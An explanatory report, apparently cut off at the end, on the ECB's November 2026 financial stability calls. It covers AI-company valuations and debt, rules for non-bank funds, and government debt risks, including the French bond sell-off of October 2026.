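# The ECB's November 2026 calls for reform to protect the financial system from AI and government-debt risks

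## What the ECB asked for in November 2026, and who could act on it

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the central bank of the European Union countries that use the euro. Its main task is to keep prices stable, but it also supervises the largest banks in those countries and watches for dangers to the whole financial system. It publishes its findings twice a year in the Financial Stability Review ("the Review" below, meaning the edition of 18 November 2026 unless another date is given). In that edition and in a speech two days earlier, the ECB asked for tighter rules on investment funds and other financial firms that are not banks, sounder government budgets, and no loosening of the safeguards on banks. It was worried mainly about government debt and the high valuations of companies tied to artificial intelligence (AI).

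On Monday 16 November, ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić opened Euro Finance Week, a yearly gathering of financiers in Frankfurt, with an address by video link, the ECB's *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB Vice-President Vujčić Ties Market Finance Push to Stronger Safeguards* (2026), his key message was that Europe needs more market-based finance (companies raising money from investors instead of borrowing from banks) but must build stronger safeguards alongside it. Within the hour, Dow Jones Newswires had published the report that became Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026). The headline's "overhauls" is stronger than anything Vujčić says in the story, where he asks for "safeguards" and, for hedge funds, for "considering" limits.

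The Review followed on Wednesday 18 November, with an ECB press release titled *Risks from AI valuations, fiscal imbalances and geoeconomic tensions weigh on financial stability outlook* (2026).

The timing does not suggest an emergency, because the Vice-President customarily opens Euro Finance Week shortly before the Review comes out. In *Financial stability in the euro area* (2025), Vujčić's predecessor, Luis de Guindos, told the previous year's audience that he had done so every year since he joined the ECB. De Guindos still held the post on 27 May 2026, when Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns of elevated financial stability risks amid geoeconomic shock* (2026) quoted him on the spring Review. Vujčić, a former governor of Croatia's central bank, signed the November Review. He returned to the subject at an ECB conference on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations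 and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). The next Review is due on 26 May 2027.

### The calls

Vujčić set out the requests about funds in the speech. Those about budgets and banks are clearest in the Review.

- Investment funds should bring the terms on which investors can take their money out closer to the speed at which the funds can sell what they own.
- Money market funds, which hold very short-term debt and which investors use much like a bank deposit, should keep larger buffers of cash and easily sold assets, and should be able to use them under stress.
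- For hedge funds, Morningstar quotes Vujčić as proposing that authorities consider limits on leverage (the size of an investor's positions relative to its own money) and minimum levels for the collateral behind trades made with borrowed money.
- Non-banks as a group should come under system-wide safeguards, an idea to which the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026) devotes a section calling for "a macroprudential lens" across all the rules for the sector.
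- Governments should reduce their deficits, a step that Vujčić's foreword to the Review describes as "overdue".
- National authorities should leave banks' capital buffers (loss-absorbing funds above the legal minimum) and the existing limits on household borrowing in place, while banks and public bodies face cyber threats that AI is making worse.

The cybersecurity item is the vaguest of these. In the foreword, Vujčić warns of rising attacks and heavy reliance on a few outside technology providers, and the ECB devoted a special feature to the link between AI and cybersecurity. Both describe a risk more than they propose a specific measure, whereas the hedge fund item is specific enough to imagine the regulation that would follow.

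The ECB also wants faster progress on the savings and investments union, the EU's project to move more of Europeans' savings into capital markets, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). The ECB expects and wants the fund sector to grow, which is evidence against reading its November calls as hostile to funds.

### Non-banks, and what "macroprudential" means

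A non-bank is a financial firm that is not a bank, such as an investment fund, hedge fund, insurer, pension fund or private lender. Official documents often use "NBFI", for non-bank financial intermediation. Like banks, non-banks gather savings and pass the money on to companies and governments. But they do not take insured deposits, and they ordinarily cannot borrow from the central bank when they run short of cash. In the euro area, their assets run to tens of trillions of euros, on the same scale as those of banks.

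Most rules for funds exist to protect their investors. A fund must disclose its risks, spread its holdings and treat its investors fairly. Macroprudential policy aims instead to keep the whole financial system stable, and a fund can follow every investor-protection rule while still adding to a crisis.

Suppose a bond fund has €100 million in assets, €5 million of it in cash, and its investors ask for €10 million back in a single week. The manager hands over the cash, sells €5 million of bonds at the going price and pays everyone what they are owed. A regulator who looks only at that fund has nothing to complain about. Now suppose two hundred similar funds receive similar requests in the same week. Between them they have €1 billion of bonds to sell, other traders can see it coming, and the price drops. The drop hurts insurers and pension funds that own the same bonds. It raises borrowing costs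 for the companies that issued them, and it gives the investors who stayed in the funds a reason to leave too. Every manager behaved properly, and the damage came from all of them doing the same thing at once. (The figures are invented; the mechanism is the one that worries the ECB.)

EconoTimes reports that the ECB cited as precedents in the Review the market turmoil of March 2020 and the September 2022 crisis in British government bonds, when non-banks with concentrated positions and shared sources of cash made matters worse.

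After the 2008 financial crisis, governments built a macroprudential regime for banks. Its main tool is the capital buffer, which authorities can raise in good times and release in bad ones so that banks can take losses without cutting off credit. Non-banks have no equivalent on that scale. The ECB calls the safeguards in parts of the non-bank sector "less developed", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

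### Who could act

Most of the calls are advice, because the ECB's legal powers are strongest over banks, where it was asking for least.

The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banking groups, a little over a hundred in total, and sets individual capital requirements for each. National authorities set macroprudential buffers for their own countries, and the ECB can then raise the buffers that EU law provides for but cannot lower them. Limits on how much households can borrow relative to their income or the value of a home rest on national law, and the ECB cannot tighten them.

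Even with banks, the ECB works largely by persuasion. Newsquawk's *ECB Paper* summarises a statement in which the Governing Council, the ECB's main decision-making body, "calls on" national authorities to maintain the banking system's resilience. The wording implies that the Council expects those authorities to decide.

Other authorities often do decide as the ECB wants. On average, national authorities tightened their macroprudential stance in 2025, according to Newsquawk's *European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) Annual report*. EconoTimes reports that every country in the banking union, the group of states whose large banks the ECB supervises, now has some form of buffer that it can release under stress, and that three plan increases. The three are Croatia, which will raise its countercyclical buffer from 2% to 2.25% in October 2027, Lithuania and Cyprus. This doesn't prove that they acted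 because the ECB asked. But it probably helps that in all three countries the central bank makes the decision and its governor sits on the ECB's Governing Council, so the people giving the advice and those receiving it overlap.

The ECB mostly cannot change the rules for funds itself. The rules on withdrawal terms, money market funds' buffers and hedge funds' leverage come from EU legislation. The European Commission proposes that legislation, and the European Parliament and the member governments must both pass it. National securities regulators then authorise and supervise the funds. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency in Paris, coordinates those regulators and drafts technical standards. The ECB can give a formal opinion on a draft law, and its Vice-President can call for changes in speeches. Measures that need new legislation can easily take years.

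The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that the ECB's President chairs, can issue warnings and recommendations about any part of the financial system, including funds. Authorities that receive a recommendation must comply or explain why they have not, but the Board cannot force them to comply. Newsquawk notes that the Board has agreed a strategy based on viewing risk across sectors and the whole EU, which is close to what the ECB wants for non-banks.

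The ECB has some indirect influence over hedge funds. They borrow from banks, and a bank's supervisor can question how much it lends them and against what collateral. The ECB also decides who may borrow from it, which at present essentially means banks. *Vujcic* (Bentzien, 2026), a German-language Dow Jones report, reports the Vice-President as saying that opening the central bank's balance sheet to non-banks could be discussed again. A fund that could borrow from the ECB in a panic would have less need to dump its bonds. But it might also hold less cash beforehand, which would work against the rest of what Vujčić was asking for.

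The ECB has no say over national budgets, so calling reform "overdue" does not oblige any government to act. National governments propose budgets and parliaments vote on them, within EU fiscal rules that the Commission and the member governments enforce. The EU treaties forbid the ECB to lend to governments directly. Its interest rates influence what governments pay to borrow, but it sets those rates to control inflation and could hardly say openly that it was using them to discipline a government.

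### What had changed in a year

Vujčić said that the ECB had been aware of most of the risks in the Review for some time, but that AI and sovereign debt stood out compared with a year earlier. Readers can check this against the two previous editions, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025) and *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026).

| Edition | Main risks | On AI |
|---|---|---|
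| ECB, November 2025 | Stretched valuations in concentrated markets, which non-banks could turn into a deeper fall; weak public finances in some advanced economies; banks' loans to firms hit by tariffs, and banks' ties to non-banks | The biggest technology firms have strong earnings and "little debt" |
| ECB, May 2026 | Long geopolitical tensions combined with doubts about public finances; scarce liquidity and high leverage among non-banks; banks' exposure to non-banks and to struggling borrowers | AI could make existing businesses obsolete; software shares have fallen |
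| ECB, November 2026 | AI valuations; fiscal imbalances; geoeconomic tensions | AI firms are taking on more debt, and circular financing obscures real demand |

He was right about AI, and the change was sharper than his phrasing suggests. In November 2025 the ECB warned that AI earnings might disappoint. But it also distinguished the "hyperscalers", the American giants that run the largest data centres, from the unprofitable companies of the dotcom bubble, partly by pointing to the absence of debt. That argument no longer held a year later. Vujčić writes in his foreword that AI-related firms continue to add debt to their balance sheets, and Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB drew the comparison it had earlier resisted. In May 2026 the ECB's new worry was instead that AI might succeed well enough to ruin other companies, though it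 also noted how far share prices depended on continued optimism about the technology.

The claim fits sovereign debt less well, at least judging by the list of risks. Weak public finances were already one of the three main risks in November 2025, and de Guindos also named sovereign risk in major economies in a speech that month (Insurance Journal, 2025). But the debt had since become more expensive to carry. In 2025 the ECB reported that rating upgrades had narrowed the gaps between several countries' yields and Germany's. Then war broke out in the Middle East on 28 February 2026, energy prices jumped and inflation rose. By November major central banks were raising interest rates, and long-term government bond yields were at their highest in two decades, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

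Tariffs, which featured throughout the 2025 edition, became less prominent, and so to a degree did banks. In the foreword, Vujčić describes banks' direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets as not material and sees the danger in their links with non-banks.

The ECB's request about non-banks hardly changed. In November 2025 it wanted new macroprudential tools for funds' liquidity and leverage, and in May 2026 it wanted "enhanced macroprudential powers" for the same purpose. The proposals are therefore older than the two risks that Vujčić used to introduce them. They were probably never meant for one specific shock, since a fund that cannot sell its bonds fast enough to repay its investors has the same problem whether they are leaving because of a tariff, a war or a chipmaker's bad results. This explanation seems better than the one a fund manager might fairly suspect, that the ECB had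 its proposals ready and was waiting for a reason to make them.

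## How a fall in AI valuations could spread through European finance

The ECB expects that a fall in the value of AI companies would spread to Europe, mainly through investment funds. It expects this even though most of the companies building AI are American, much of their financing comes from American investors, and euro area banks have little direct exposure to them. Its reasoning starts with how much the companies are spending and, increasingly, borrowing.

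### Spending more than they earn

Vujčić estimated in his speech that total investment by the leading US technology companies would reach $5.5 trillion by 2030, Morningstar reports. Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of their earnings. In 2026 most of them spent more on AI infrastructure than their operations generated in cash, so their free cash flow (what remains after investment) turned negative, according to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report on the Review.

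So they borrow, and in 2025 they issued about $120 billion of corporate bonds, up from an average of about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. In 2026 they have sold over $200 billion in the US market alone, Colliander reports, and now rival financial firms as the largest issuers there.

The companies can mostly afford these large sums, and Chicago Booth stresses that the hyperscalers are not in financial difficulty. The ECB worries more about obligations that don't appear as debt. These are a main subject of the Review's Box 3, "The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability", in which six ECB authors compare the boom with the years before the 2008 crisis.

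*European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an ECB estimate that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. The companies were Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the AI developer Anthropic.

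According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, a hyperscaler can keep a data centre off its books by setting up a separate company with partners to build it. Investors put in some of the money, and the new company borrows the rest from private lenders. The hyperscaler usually keeps only a minority stake, but it signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing capacity, and it may add guarantees. Lenders rely on that commitment, but under US accounting rules the hyperscaler does not record the lease until the data centre is in use. Lichtenberg gives the example of Hyperion, Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the joint venture behind it, which kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet.

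The $4 trillion figure depends heavily on what is counted. A day earlier, the US Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, using a different method. The rating agency S&P, cited by Chicago Booth, found about $675 billion, but it counted only signed leases that had not yet begun. Adding up commitments along a supply chain can also count the same spending twice. If Anthropic promises to rent computing power from Amazon, and Amazon promises to buy the chips to supply it, the total may include both promises even though they relate to the same data centre. A promise to buy chips in three years' time is also less binding than a bond, since the buyer may be able to renegotiate. Even so, S&P's narrow figure is more than three times what the hyperscalers have raised from US bonds this year.

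If earnings disappoint, the ECB expects that this debt would "gradually be recognised on balance sheets" and that the companies' ratings would suffer. The companies would have to record the leases on their balance sheets anyway as the data centres opened, but by then their profits might no longer cover them.

### Deals that go in circles

Some of the demand for AI hardware comes from companies that the sellers have funded. Vujčić gave the example of chipmakers and cloud providers that invest in AI labs, which then commit to buying their hardware and services.

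In a made-up example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of extra sales, and if investors value it at ten times its sales, its market value rises by $100 billion even though no outside customer has yet paid for anything. Lichtenberg also points to a footnote in which the ECB traces "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon to gains on their stakes in Anthropic, so such investments can raise reported profits as well as sales.

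Outsiders can't easily tell from the chipmaker's accounts how much demand would remain if it stopped financing the lab. Suppliers can legitimately finance their customers, and the lab may well find paying users for everything it builds.

In Box 3, the ECB also warns that much of the debt will outlast the useful life of what it paid for, particularly advanced chips. It adds that investors demand higher yields on hyperscalers' bonds than on those of other companies with the same credit rating, which it thinks may mean that investors find the ratings too generous. That is plausible, but in *Big tech, big debt*, an ECB blog post from August, Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) also suggest that investors want a discount because they know many more of these bonds are coming.

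### Big technology companies in the euro bond market

European investors can now lend to the hyperscalers in euros. Box 4, "Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market: implications for investors", examines this development. Duquerroy and colleagues had covered much of the same material in August, using data on new bonds and the main bond indices up to 20 August. They found that hyperscalers had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding, slightly over 1% of the benchmark indices for corporate bonds in euros. US technology giants accounted for a much larger share of new euro bonds from non-financial companies, almost 10%, and Amazon had made the largest such sale on record.

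Colliander reports that by November the hyperscalers accounted for nearly 8% of investment-grade euro bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) with more than ten years to run. This share is far above 1% because the hyperscalers borrow for long periods, which European companies seldom do. Insurers and pension funds need long-term bonds because they owe money decades ahead, and Duquerroy and colleagues found strong demand from both. Hyperscalers' debt made up 15% of the growth in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026.

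The market has absorbed the hyperscalers' bonds so far. Demand for them weakened a little after the middle of the year, while demand for euro area companies' bonds held up, though some European issuers reportedly avoided selling on the same days as the hyperscalers. The hyperscalers' bonds also offer investors highly rated debt and exposure to the technology sector, which European bond indices mostly lack. But an insurer that buys the bonds to diversify may already own the same companies' shares through its funds, and would then lose on both at once if the companies' valuations fell.

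### Share offerings on the scale of the dotcom boom

AI companies are also selling shares to the general public for the first time, through initial public offerings (IPOs). Special feature C of the Review, "Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing", covers such offerings. ECB staff estimate that American IPOs will raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025, according to Colliander. SpaceX went public in June, and Anthropic was due to begin trading on 19 November, the day after the Review came out.

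The $212 billion equals roughly two-thirds of 1% of US GDP, which puts 2026 on course to pass the peak of the dotcom boom by the same measure. Vujčić noted that such surges have often coincided with market peaks. The likely reason is that founders and early investors know their company better than anyone and prefer to sell when buyers will pay the most. When many of them sell at once, it suggests that they find the price attractive. The ECB also warns that large listings can pass "unquantified risk" ("okvantifierad risk" in Colliander's Swedish) to buyers who know less, including small savers. Index funds make this easier because they must buy a share once it enters the index they track, whatever its price.

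New shares also have to find buyers. American companies used to spend about $1 trillion a year buying back their own stock, which steadily reduced the supply, according to The News International's *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs flood US stock market with new supply* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 net issuance instead reached $612.8 billion, three times the first quarter's figure. (The Federal Reserve normally states such flows at an annual rate and counts far more than IPOs, so this number and the $212 billion are not comparable.)

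The IPO comparison is a fairly weak warning signal. There have been only a handful of these waves, and the dotcom wave consisted of hundreds of small companies, many with hardly any revenue, whereas a few giants can account for much of the total in 2026. The comparison supports a suspicion that investors are too optimistic, but it can't be used to predict when their optimism will end.

### Who in the euro area is exposed

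The best-known figure is that euro area households hold about €440 billion in US technology shares. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), another ECB blog post from August, calculated this by combining the ECB's statistics on who holds which securities with data that trace investment funds' holdings to the people who own the funds. The tracing matters because most of the exposure is through funds. A saver who buys a cheap global index fund may not know how much of it is invested in seven American companies. The data are from the third quarter of 2025, so the current figure could be quite different.

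Andersson and colleagues describe the exposure of insurers and pension funds as significant but give no figure in their text, and press reports disagree on the amount. The news report *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts* gives about the same amount as for households, while the Catalan newspaper Ara gives about €200 billion. Both could be right if insurers and pension funds hold about €200 billion each, but that is a guess.

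Colliander reports from the Review that non-banks in general have between 16% and 26% of their shareholdings in US technology and AI companies. Investment funds have also started buying AI companies' bonds.

Private credit, or loans that specialised funds make outside banks and the public bond market, is the hardest part to measure. These funds finance many of the separate companies that build data centres, and get some of their own money from insurers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reports that BIS officials warned in March that these arrangements were increasing the funds' and insurers' exposure to the hyperscalers. According to Colliander's *ECB varnar* (2026), Vujčić spoke of high leverage, poor transparency and links to banks and insurers.

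For its May 2026 Review, the ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit worldwide and found "limited" direct losses for euro area institutions, according to *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* on FT中文网, the Financial Times's Chinese site. Larger losses followed in the simulation when risky loans, bonds and shares also lost value, mainly affecting insurers and pension funds.

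ECB President Christine Lagarde made a similar point in a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November. Euro area exposure to AI-related debt "remains low for now", Lagarde (2026) wrote, so falling share prices and contagion between markets would probably cause most of the harm.

### From bad news to forced sales

A fall in AI valuations could begin when AI companies disappoint investors. The Brussels Times reports that the ECB has in mind trouble with financing and competition from cheaper AI models. Lagarde adds shortages of energy, chips or grid connections. Any of these could happen even if the technology succeeds. For example, a cheap open-source model that matched its expensive rivals would benefit users but badly hurt anyone who had lent against those rivals' future profits.

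Next, prices fall, and they could fall a long way because expectations are so high. Lagarde notes that analysts expect earnings per share in the technology part of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, to grow by around 45% a year over the next three to five years. At that rate, earnings would triple in three years and rise more than sixfold in five. If they instead grew by 20% a year, which is still fast, after five years they would be less than 40% of the expected level.

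Some savers then respond to their losses by asking for their money back. A fund with little cash must sell assets to repay them. In a box in its May 2026 Review, the ECB found that funds had limited cash buffers and that some had invested borrowed money in US technology shares. Andersson and colleagues expect funds to start with the assets that are easiest to sell, then turn to harder-to-sell ones as falling prices lead more investors to withdraw. Rules that tie a fund's withdrawal terms to the assets it owns aim to prevent these forced sales.

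This step is less certain than the ones before it. Shares in Nvidia or Microsoft are among the easiest assets to sell, so a fund that holds only such shares can repay its investors quickly, even if at a loss. Households also increasingly own exchange-traded funds, whose investors mostly sell to one another on the stock exchange without withdrawing money from the fund. The ECB's mechanism applies most clearly to mixed funds, where losses on American shares lead investors to withdraw money and the manager can raise the cash only by selling European corporate bonds or smaller companies' shares.

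Those sales spread the losses to people who never bought AI shares. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that euro area shares are much cheaper relative to earnings than American ones, and that "old economy" companies dominate the euro area market. They still expect euro area shares to fall, because the two markets have historically moved closely together. It would then be more expensive for European companies to raise money.

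A fall in AI valuations would reach banks last. In September their share of problem loans was a record low of 2.2%, according to Colliander. But they increasingly rely on non-banks for funding, and a fund that needs cash may withdraw deposits or stop buying a bank's bonds. The ECB's account is least developed on how much strain this would cause. In Vujčić's worst case, AI, government debt and non-banks all go wrong together. Andersson and colleagues add that governments and central banks have markedly less room to cushion a fall than they had after the dotcom crash.

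The first links in this chain have already occurred on a small scale. In July 2026 the American hedge fund Situational Awareness came close to collapse after its leveraged bets on AI went wrong, and the assets it managed shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion, Colliander reports. In August Andersson and colleagues still described US share valuations as near their historical peak, so the damage evidently did not bring down the market. This is slight evidence against the idea that any large forced sale must spread, though one fund's troubles are a much milder test than simultaneous withdrawals from thousands.

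### The case that the prices are justified

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, put the optimistic view to an ECB audience in June. In *AI and Financial Stability* (2026), he argues that the hyperscalers' borrowing rests on strong and varied cash flows, and that demand for computing will keep growing because AI has uses in every industry. He also thinks the funding is safer than in earlier booms, because pension funds and insurers have made loans that run for decades and, unlike bank depositors, cannot ask for their money back overnight. If AI disappoints, he expects a slower and more orderly correction than in past technology busts, with data centres and chips serving as collateral.

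Apollo, a large private lender, has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the point about funding is still good and weakens the comparison with 2008. The vehicles that brought trouble to Citigroup in 2007, which Lichtenberg uses as his parallel, bought long-term assets with short-term loans and failed when lenders would not renew the loans. A data centre with a twenty-year loan cannot fail that way. Slok's argument about collateral is weaker, because the chips in a data centre will not last twenty years even if the building does, and the ECB's complaint was about the chips. His argument about cash flows is also weaker now that most hyperscalers spend more than they take in.

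In the Review, the ECB accepts that AI may deliver large productivity gains, and it notes that euro area economic data beat expectations from July to October 2026. It attributes the economy's resilience partly to optimism about AI's effect on productivity, which has supported markets, investment and growth. A bubble would have the same effects while it lasted. Better evidence of productivity gains would be profits at the companies that buy AI, earned from customers whom no chipmaker is funding.

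Official opinion has also been calmer than the November headlines. In January the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability "moderate", though it said that the boom's survival depended on high earnings expectations and that share prices had risen far above what debt markets implied. The ECB stops short of calling AI a bubble, and Vujčić described the outlook for earnings as "highly uncertain", which means they could exceed expectations as well as fall short.

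Andersson and colleagues go further than Vujčić and call a correction likely, even if today's prices are rational. They draw on work by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi. When a technology is new, nobody knows how much it will be worth, and a small chance of enormous success justifies a high share price. Investors can tolerate the risk because a failure would hurt only a few companies, and they can spread their money across others. Once the whole economy has adopted the technology, a failure would hurt everything they own, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the same profits. Share prices can therefore fall while the technology succeeds, unless profits grow fast enough to compensate.

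The argument explains why the ECB can praise AI and fear AI share prices without contradicting itself, but it is much less useful as a forecast. Andersson and colleagues admit that nobody can know the timing, and that prices could end up well above today's even after a correction. Their examples (the railway, electricity, radio and internet booms) are also famous partly because they ended in crashes. A forecast with no date or size is very hard to prove wrong and is a poor reason for savers to sell. It is a better reason for regulators to check whether funds could repay their investors, because that work takes years and has to be finished before anyone knows whether it was needed.

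## Government debt: the call for overdue budget consolidation

Vujčić calls for "overdue" fiscal consolidation (shrinking a budget deficit by spending less or taxing more) in a single sentence of his foreword to the Review. He says there that it is urgent because "news-sensitive, leveraged investors" play a growing part in the government bond market. He names no country, amount or deadline in the foreword. According to Morningstar's report of the speech, he warned that higher borrowing costs and weak growth prospects could "rekindle concerns in highly indebted countries", but did not ask for any action.

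Central bankers have long told governments to borrow less, usually because the debt is large. Vujčić also pointed to who holds the debt. A government whose lenders may sell its bonds after a bad headline has less time to put its budget in order than one whose lenders are pension funds, as France had found out a month earlier.

### Why yields were at two-decade highs

A long-term bond's yield is roughly the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the bond's life, plus an extra return for the risk of lending for so long. That includes the risk that the borrower struggles to repay.

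The war in the Middle East pushed up government bond yields, because central banks raised rates to contain the inflation that followed. *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) article by Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), reports that the average ten-year yield of the G7 countries rose by more than a percentage point between February and September 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, attributes the rise in British yields mainly to higher expected policy rates. It gives fiscal and political uncertainty more weight in other countries, "particularly France".

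The second part depends on how many investors are willing to hold bonds for a long time, and the ECB sees fewer of them. *Bce*, an Italian wire report on the Review by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, describes the ECB's findings. The ECB and the euro area's national central banks no longer buy government bonds with newly created money, as they did during quantitative easing. A Dutch pension reform has reduced the need of some of Europe's largest pension funds for long-dated bonds. Japanese investors, important holders of euro area government debt and especially French debt, have been cutting their long-term holdings since 2022.

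For years Japanese life insurers could earn very little at home, so French bonds looked attractive even after the cost of insuring against a rise in the yen. As Japanese yields rise, these insurers can get a decent return at home. The ECB warns that higher Japanese yields or currency movements could lead these investors to sell more. But so far other foreigners have more than replaced them in France. Non-residents held 55.9% of French public bodies' long-term debt securities at the end of March 2026, up from 54.6% three months earlier, according to Qi Qi (2026), in *法德利差再破150基点，法国国债正在被重新“开价”*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. The ECB is concerned about the kind of buyer replacing them, because foreign investors, investment funds and hedge funds tend to buy when prices are rising and sell when they are falling.

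These pressures affected some countries more than others. On 22 October Germany's ten-year yield was about 3.4% and France's was 5.11%. At the end of 2024 Germany's public debt was a little over 60% of GDP, France's about 113% and Italy's about 135%. Qi reports that the French finance ministry expects France's debt to reach 119.3% of GDP in 2026 and 121.7% in 2027.

Italian spreads rose only slightly during the October sell-off, even though Italy has a heavier debt burden than France. The most likely explanation is the direction in which each country's finances were moving. Italy had recently been collecting more than it spent before interest, while France's deficit was 5.1% of GDP in 2025 and heading for 5.4% in 2026. Investors apparently tolerate a large debt if they believe the government has it under control.

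### The French sell-off of October 2026

Selling of French bonds picked up at the end of September and became heavy on 1 October, after France's fiscal watchdog criticised the government's budget proposals as too optimistic. The next day, the gap between French and German ten-year bond yields reached 1.54 percentage points, the widest since 2011, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund trade unwinds amplify French bond market rout*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

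The protests then grew, with high-school students, unions and teachers demonstrating on 6 October. Two days later, MarketWatch's *French bonds are suffering through its worst decade since 1803* (2026) compared bondholders' losses with those of the decade that included the Reign of Terror. The government estimated that about 550,000 people marched in Paris, Lyon, Marseille and other cities on 17 October. Two nights later, the authorities imposed partial curfews to prevent more rioting. Qi reports that the ten-year yield closed at 4.93% on 20 October. Euronews' *French government 10-year bond yield tops 5% for first time since 2002* (2026) reported that it passed 5% the following day.

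The yield reached 5.14% on 22 October, its highest since July 2002, and the spread reached 173.58 basis points, its widest since November 2011, according to Reuters' *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026). The ten-year yield rose 68 basis points over October, according to *Haircuts Are Becoming the Price of Leverage* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net.

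Reuters attributes the selling to doubts about whether France could repair its finances, the difficulty of passing a budget, the protests and the presidential election due in 2027. A report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, *Haushaltssorgen treiben Risikoaufschlag französischer Anleihen auf 15-Jahreshoch* (2026), describes violent protests against planned spending cuts. Investors sold because they doubted that the government would reduce its deficit, and the protests against its attempt to do so deepened their doubts. Those who call consolidation "overdue" therefore have to consider that a government can lose the market's confidence by trying to consolidate and failing.

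Hedge funds made the fall steeper. Taula Capital Management, Balyasny Asset Management and others had bet on the gap between French bond yields and the rates on interest-rate swaps, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. A swap is a contract to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, and a fund can use it to cancel out the effect of general movements in interest rates. A fund in this trade owns French bonds, bought largely with borrowed money, and profits if French yields fall relative to swap rates. If French yields instead rise by 0.3 percentage points relative to swap rates, a ten-year bond loses about 2.4% of its value relative to the hedge, and a fund with €20 of bonds for every €1 of its own money loses nearly half of that money. It then has to sell bonds, which pushes yields up further and adds to other funds' losses.

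Nobody has measured precisely how much this mattered. Marion Le Morhedec, who runs bond investments at Fidelity International, thought hedge funds could account for about half of the recent moves in the spread, and pointed to heavy trading on the futures exchange Eurex. Qi cites figures compatible with this. In early October, daily volume in French ten-year futures jumped from 560,000 contracts to 950,000, and the number of open contracts rose from 930,000 to 1.12 million. The rise in open contracts means that some traders were opening new positions as well as closing old ones, perhaps to bet on a further fall or to insure against it. So forced selling by funds caught in a losing trade was probably only part of the hedge fund activity.

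The Bank of England says cautiously that "market intelligence suggests" hedge funds' deleveraging contributed to the rise in French yields. Market intelligence largely means talking to people in the market, so the Bank's finding and Le Morhedec's estimate may not be fully independent, though they agree on the direction.

The episode was also contained. Spreads rose little in Italy, Spain and Portugal. French short-term funding markets stayed largely stable, according to Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off*. The Bank of England found limited spillovers to other countries' bonds. UBS analysts thought that the euro area bond sell-off had gone too far and that fundamentals could hardly explain the spreads. By 19 November the French spread had narrowed somewhat, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility*.

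The events of October therefore support Vujčić's reasoning about leveraged investors fairly well, although the same hedge funds had been buying French bonds beforehand. Those purchases presumably lowered France's borrowing costs, so part of the October rise reversed that earlier effect. The ECB accepts that hedge funds help to absorb new government debt, but it objects to how quickly they can leave the market.

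The ECB had partly foreseen the episode. In its May 2026 Review, while spreads were still low, it warned of "an abrupt repricing" of government bonds, as Dawn's *Iran war fallout amplifying Europe's financial vulnerabilities, ECB warns* (2026) reported. But it expected notably weaker growth to be the trigger. Instead, a budget and a street protest set off the fall in French bonds. Euro area economic data were beating forecasts at the time, and even French industrial sentiment improved that month.

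Since 2022 the ECB has had a programme, the Transmission Protection Instrument, for buying a country's bonds when their yields rise further than the country's circumstances justify. To qualify, a government must broadly comply with the EU's fiscal rules. France has been in the EU's excessive deficit procedure since 2024. This does not disqualify it as long as it takes the corrective steps that the other governments have asked for. But the worse France's budget looks, the harder it would be for the ECB to call a sell-off unjustified. Giada Giani, an economist at Citi, told Reuters that there is a consensus that European institutions are stronger than they were 15 years ago, but that renewed Euroscepticism limits how easily they could respond.

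### How debt grows

Whether a government's debt is under control depends on four numbers, related by a formula that finance ministries everywhere use:

change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + primary deficit

The debt ratio is debt as a share of GDP. The interest rate is the average across all existing debt, not the yield on new bonds. The growth rate is that of GDP including inflation. The primary deficit is the deficit before interest payments. The first term uses the difference between the interest and growth rates because interest increases the debt while growth increases the GDP it is measured against.

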